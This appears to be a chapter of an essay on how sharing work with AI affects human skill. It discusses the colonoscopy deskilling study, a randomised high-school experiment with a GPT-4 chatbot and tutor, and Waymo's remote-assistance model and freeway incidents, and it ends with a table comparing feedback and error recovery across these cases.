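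*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The study measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study covered the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after, when doctors used it for some examinations but not others.

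| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI had made doctors less attentive when they worked without it. If so, experienced professionals can lose some of a perceptual skill within months.

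The last row of the table shows that doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided before it was introduced. In most randomised trials, this kind of AI increases detection, so something else, such as workload, may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and tired or hurried doctors would miss more with or without the software. The patients may also have differed, because nobody assigned them at random to the earlier or later period, or to examinations with or without AI.

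Lambiotte cites this result alongside satnav as an example of deskilling, but it is weaker evidence than Casner's test, which compared the same pilots flying with and without the computer in a controlled setting. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare their unaided detection at a fixed workload.

Colonoscopy differs from navigation more in its feedback than in the kind of skill it requires. A driver who misses a turn finds out almost immediately, but a doctor who misses a polyp sees a normal-looking bowel, and the patient may not develop symptoms for years. A hospital can measure its detection rate, but it needs hundreds of examinations to notice a drop of six percentage points. An individual doctor's skill could decline for a long time without any single examination seeming to go badly.

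### Practising mathematics with a chatbot

The pilots and doctors already had their skills when the machines arrived, but students are still learning theirs. Schoolwork also lacks the usual reason for giving a task to a machine, which is that someone needs the result. Teachers set equations so students learn to solve them, and that exercise is worth doing however good the software becomes.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on it without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some also had a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and others had a tutoring version. The researchers gave the tutor the correct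 solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints instead of answers.

| Compared with books and notes only | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students often asked the plain chatbot for the answer, much as a driver lets the app choose the turn. They then did worse on the exam than students who had worked through the problems alone. Krakauer had only correlational evidence that people can do well with a tool and badly without it. This experiment supports the idea with random assignment. It also shows why a school shouldn't judge such a tool by the work students produce with it.

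The tutor's hints prevented the harm. Like the sound beacon on Microsoft's campus, the tutor made people do more of the thinking. Students who used it scored much higher in practice, but they did no measurably better on the exam than students who had no aid.

The chatbot gave the correct answer only about half the time, so students had good reason to check it, but those who most needed help were probably the least able to check it. Students with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less. GPT-4 is now several generations old. A more accurate chatbot would make fewer errors, but it would also remove one of the few reasons students had to work through the problem.

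The effect can begin much sooner than any loss of skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People with access to an AI assistant did better while they had it. When the researchers took it away after about ten minutes, those people solved fewer problems and gave up more often than people who had worked alone throughout.

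People don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes. More likely, the assistant changed how much effort seemed worthwhile, although frustration at losing it could have a similar effect. Drivers may have a similar problem, which tests of memory and skill would miss. Someone at the washed-out bridge might be able to work out the way round through C, but after years of instant new routes she may give up sooner. The experiments don't show how long the reluctance lasts. If it fades after a few minutes of working alone, it matters much less for a student with a term ahead than for a driver who has to decide now.

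### When the car drives and people advise

A driverless taxi reverses much of the division of work between a driver and a navigation app. The software does everything except choose the destination, but it can ask a person for help when it can't interpret a scene. Waymo, the largest American operator, says in *Advice, Not Control* (2026) that its remote staff answer questions and suggest what to do, but don't drive the car. The software stays in control and can reject their advice, just as a driver can reject a navigation app's.

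In a typical request, a driverless car sends a remote assistant video of cones at roadworks, and the assistant identifies which lanes are open. People therefore still handle a small part of the tactical level of driving, interpreting unusual scenes. In early 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any one time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

Such a small team works as long as the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some of them stood still at junctions and added to the traffic jams. In an invented example where 700 cars ask for help together and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits about five minutes if all 70 assistants respond. Human drivers can decide for themselves what to do at a dark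 traffic light, so they don't have to queue for advice.

A driverless car must also detect a problem before it can ask for help. In November 2026, several Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and that Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. If a car's software classifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to call the remote staff, however good they are. The error is similar to the missing bridge case, but a driverless car has nobody in the driving seat to see the barrier.

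A driverless car's fallback on city streets is usually to slow down, stop and wait, which is much less safe on a freeway, where traffic approaches from behind at high speed. Waymo's pause in freeway rides reflects this difference, since it kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

Driverless taxis show that a division of labour based on what machines currently do badly can last for decades. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 32 years after the first real-time spoken guidance. For about three decades, software could plan a trip but not drive it commercially without a person at the wheel. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, also reported by Fortune, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Although the analysis comes from the company, the basic reversal isn't in doubt.

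The old division ended in stages, with software taking over familiar streets before freeways, and ordinary traffic before unusual scenes such as a line of patrol cars. People who plan a career around a machine's weakness can therefore expect to lose the common cases first and keep the rare ones for longer. The rare cases are harder, and they support far fewer jobs because one remote assistant can handle them for dozens of cars. Handling only rare cases also gives people less everyday driving to learn from, which is a new form of Bainbridge's problem. A remote assistant who stopped driving years ago would have to judge unusual scenes without regular experience of ordinary driving.

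Other divisions of work have a better chance of lasting because they don't depend on what machines can't do. Students will still need to do their own exercises even when chatbots make no mistakes. A passenger in a driverless car names the destination because it is her trip, whether or not she is better than the software at choosing one.

### Which features carry over

Navigation is a good guide to other work shared with AI only where people can catch and correct mistakes under similar conditions. In nearly all of these cases, including both accidents of 1995, a person could refuse the machine's output. The second officer could have taken the helm at any time, and the Cali pilots could have climbed, but they didn't recognise the errors in time. Visible errors are therefore the first feature to look for, and the one most often missing outside a car.

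| Case | Frequent feedback | Visible errors | Cheap recovery | A person able to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided driving | Yes, at almost every junction | Often, if the fault is in view | Usually, at a cost of minutes | Yes |
| Royal Majesty | Little at sea, plenty near land | Hidden on the main display, visible from the deck near land | Yes, until the ship reached the shoals | Yes, by steering manually |
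| Flight 965 | Yes, on the instruments | On the map, if the pilots checked it | Only while the aircraft was high enough | Yes, but under time pressure |
| Colonoscopy with AI | No, a missed polyp may take years to cause symptoms | Not if both doctor and software miss the polyp | Only during the examination | Yes |
| Mathematics with a chatbot | On answers, yes; on learning, only at the exam | Hard to see for a student who can't do the problem | Yes, before the exam | Yes, though asking is easier |
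| Driverless taxi | Yes, to the software | Only if the software or an onlooker recognises the problem | Usually on a quiet street, less so on a freeway | Partly; remote staff advise but the software decides |
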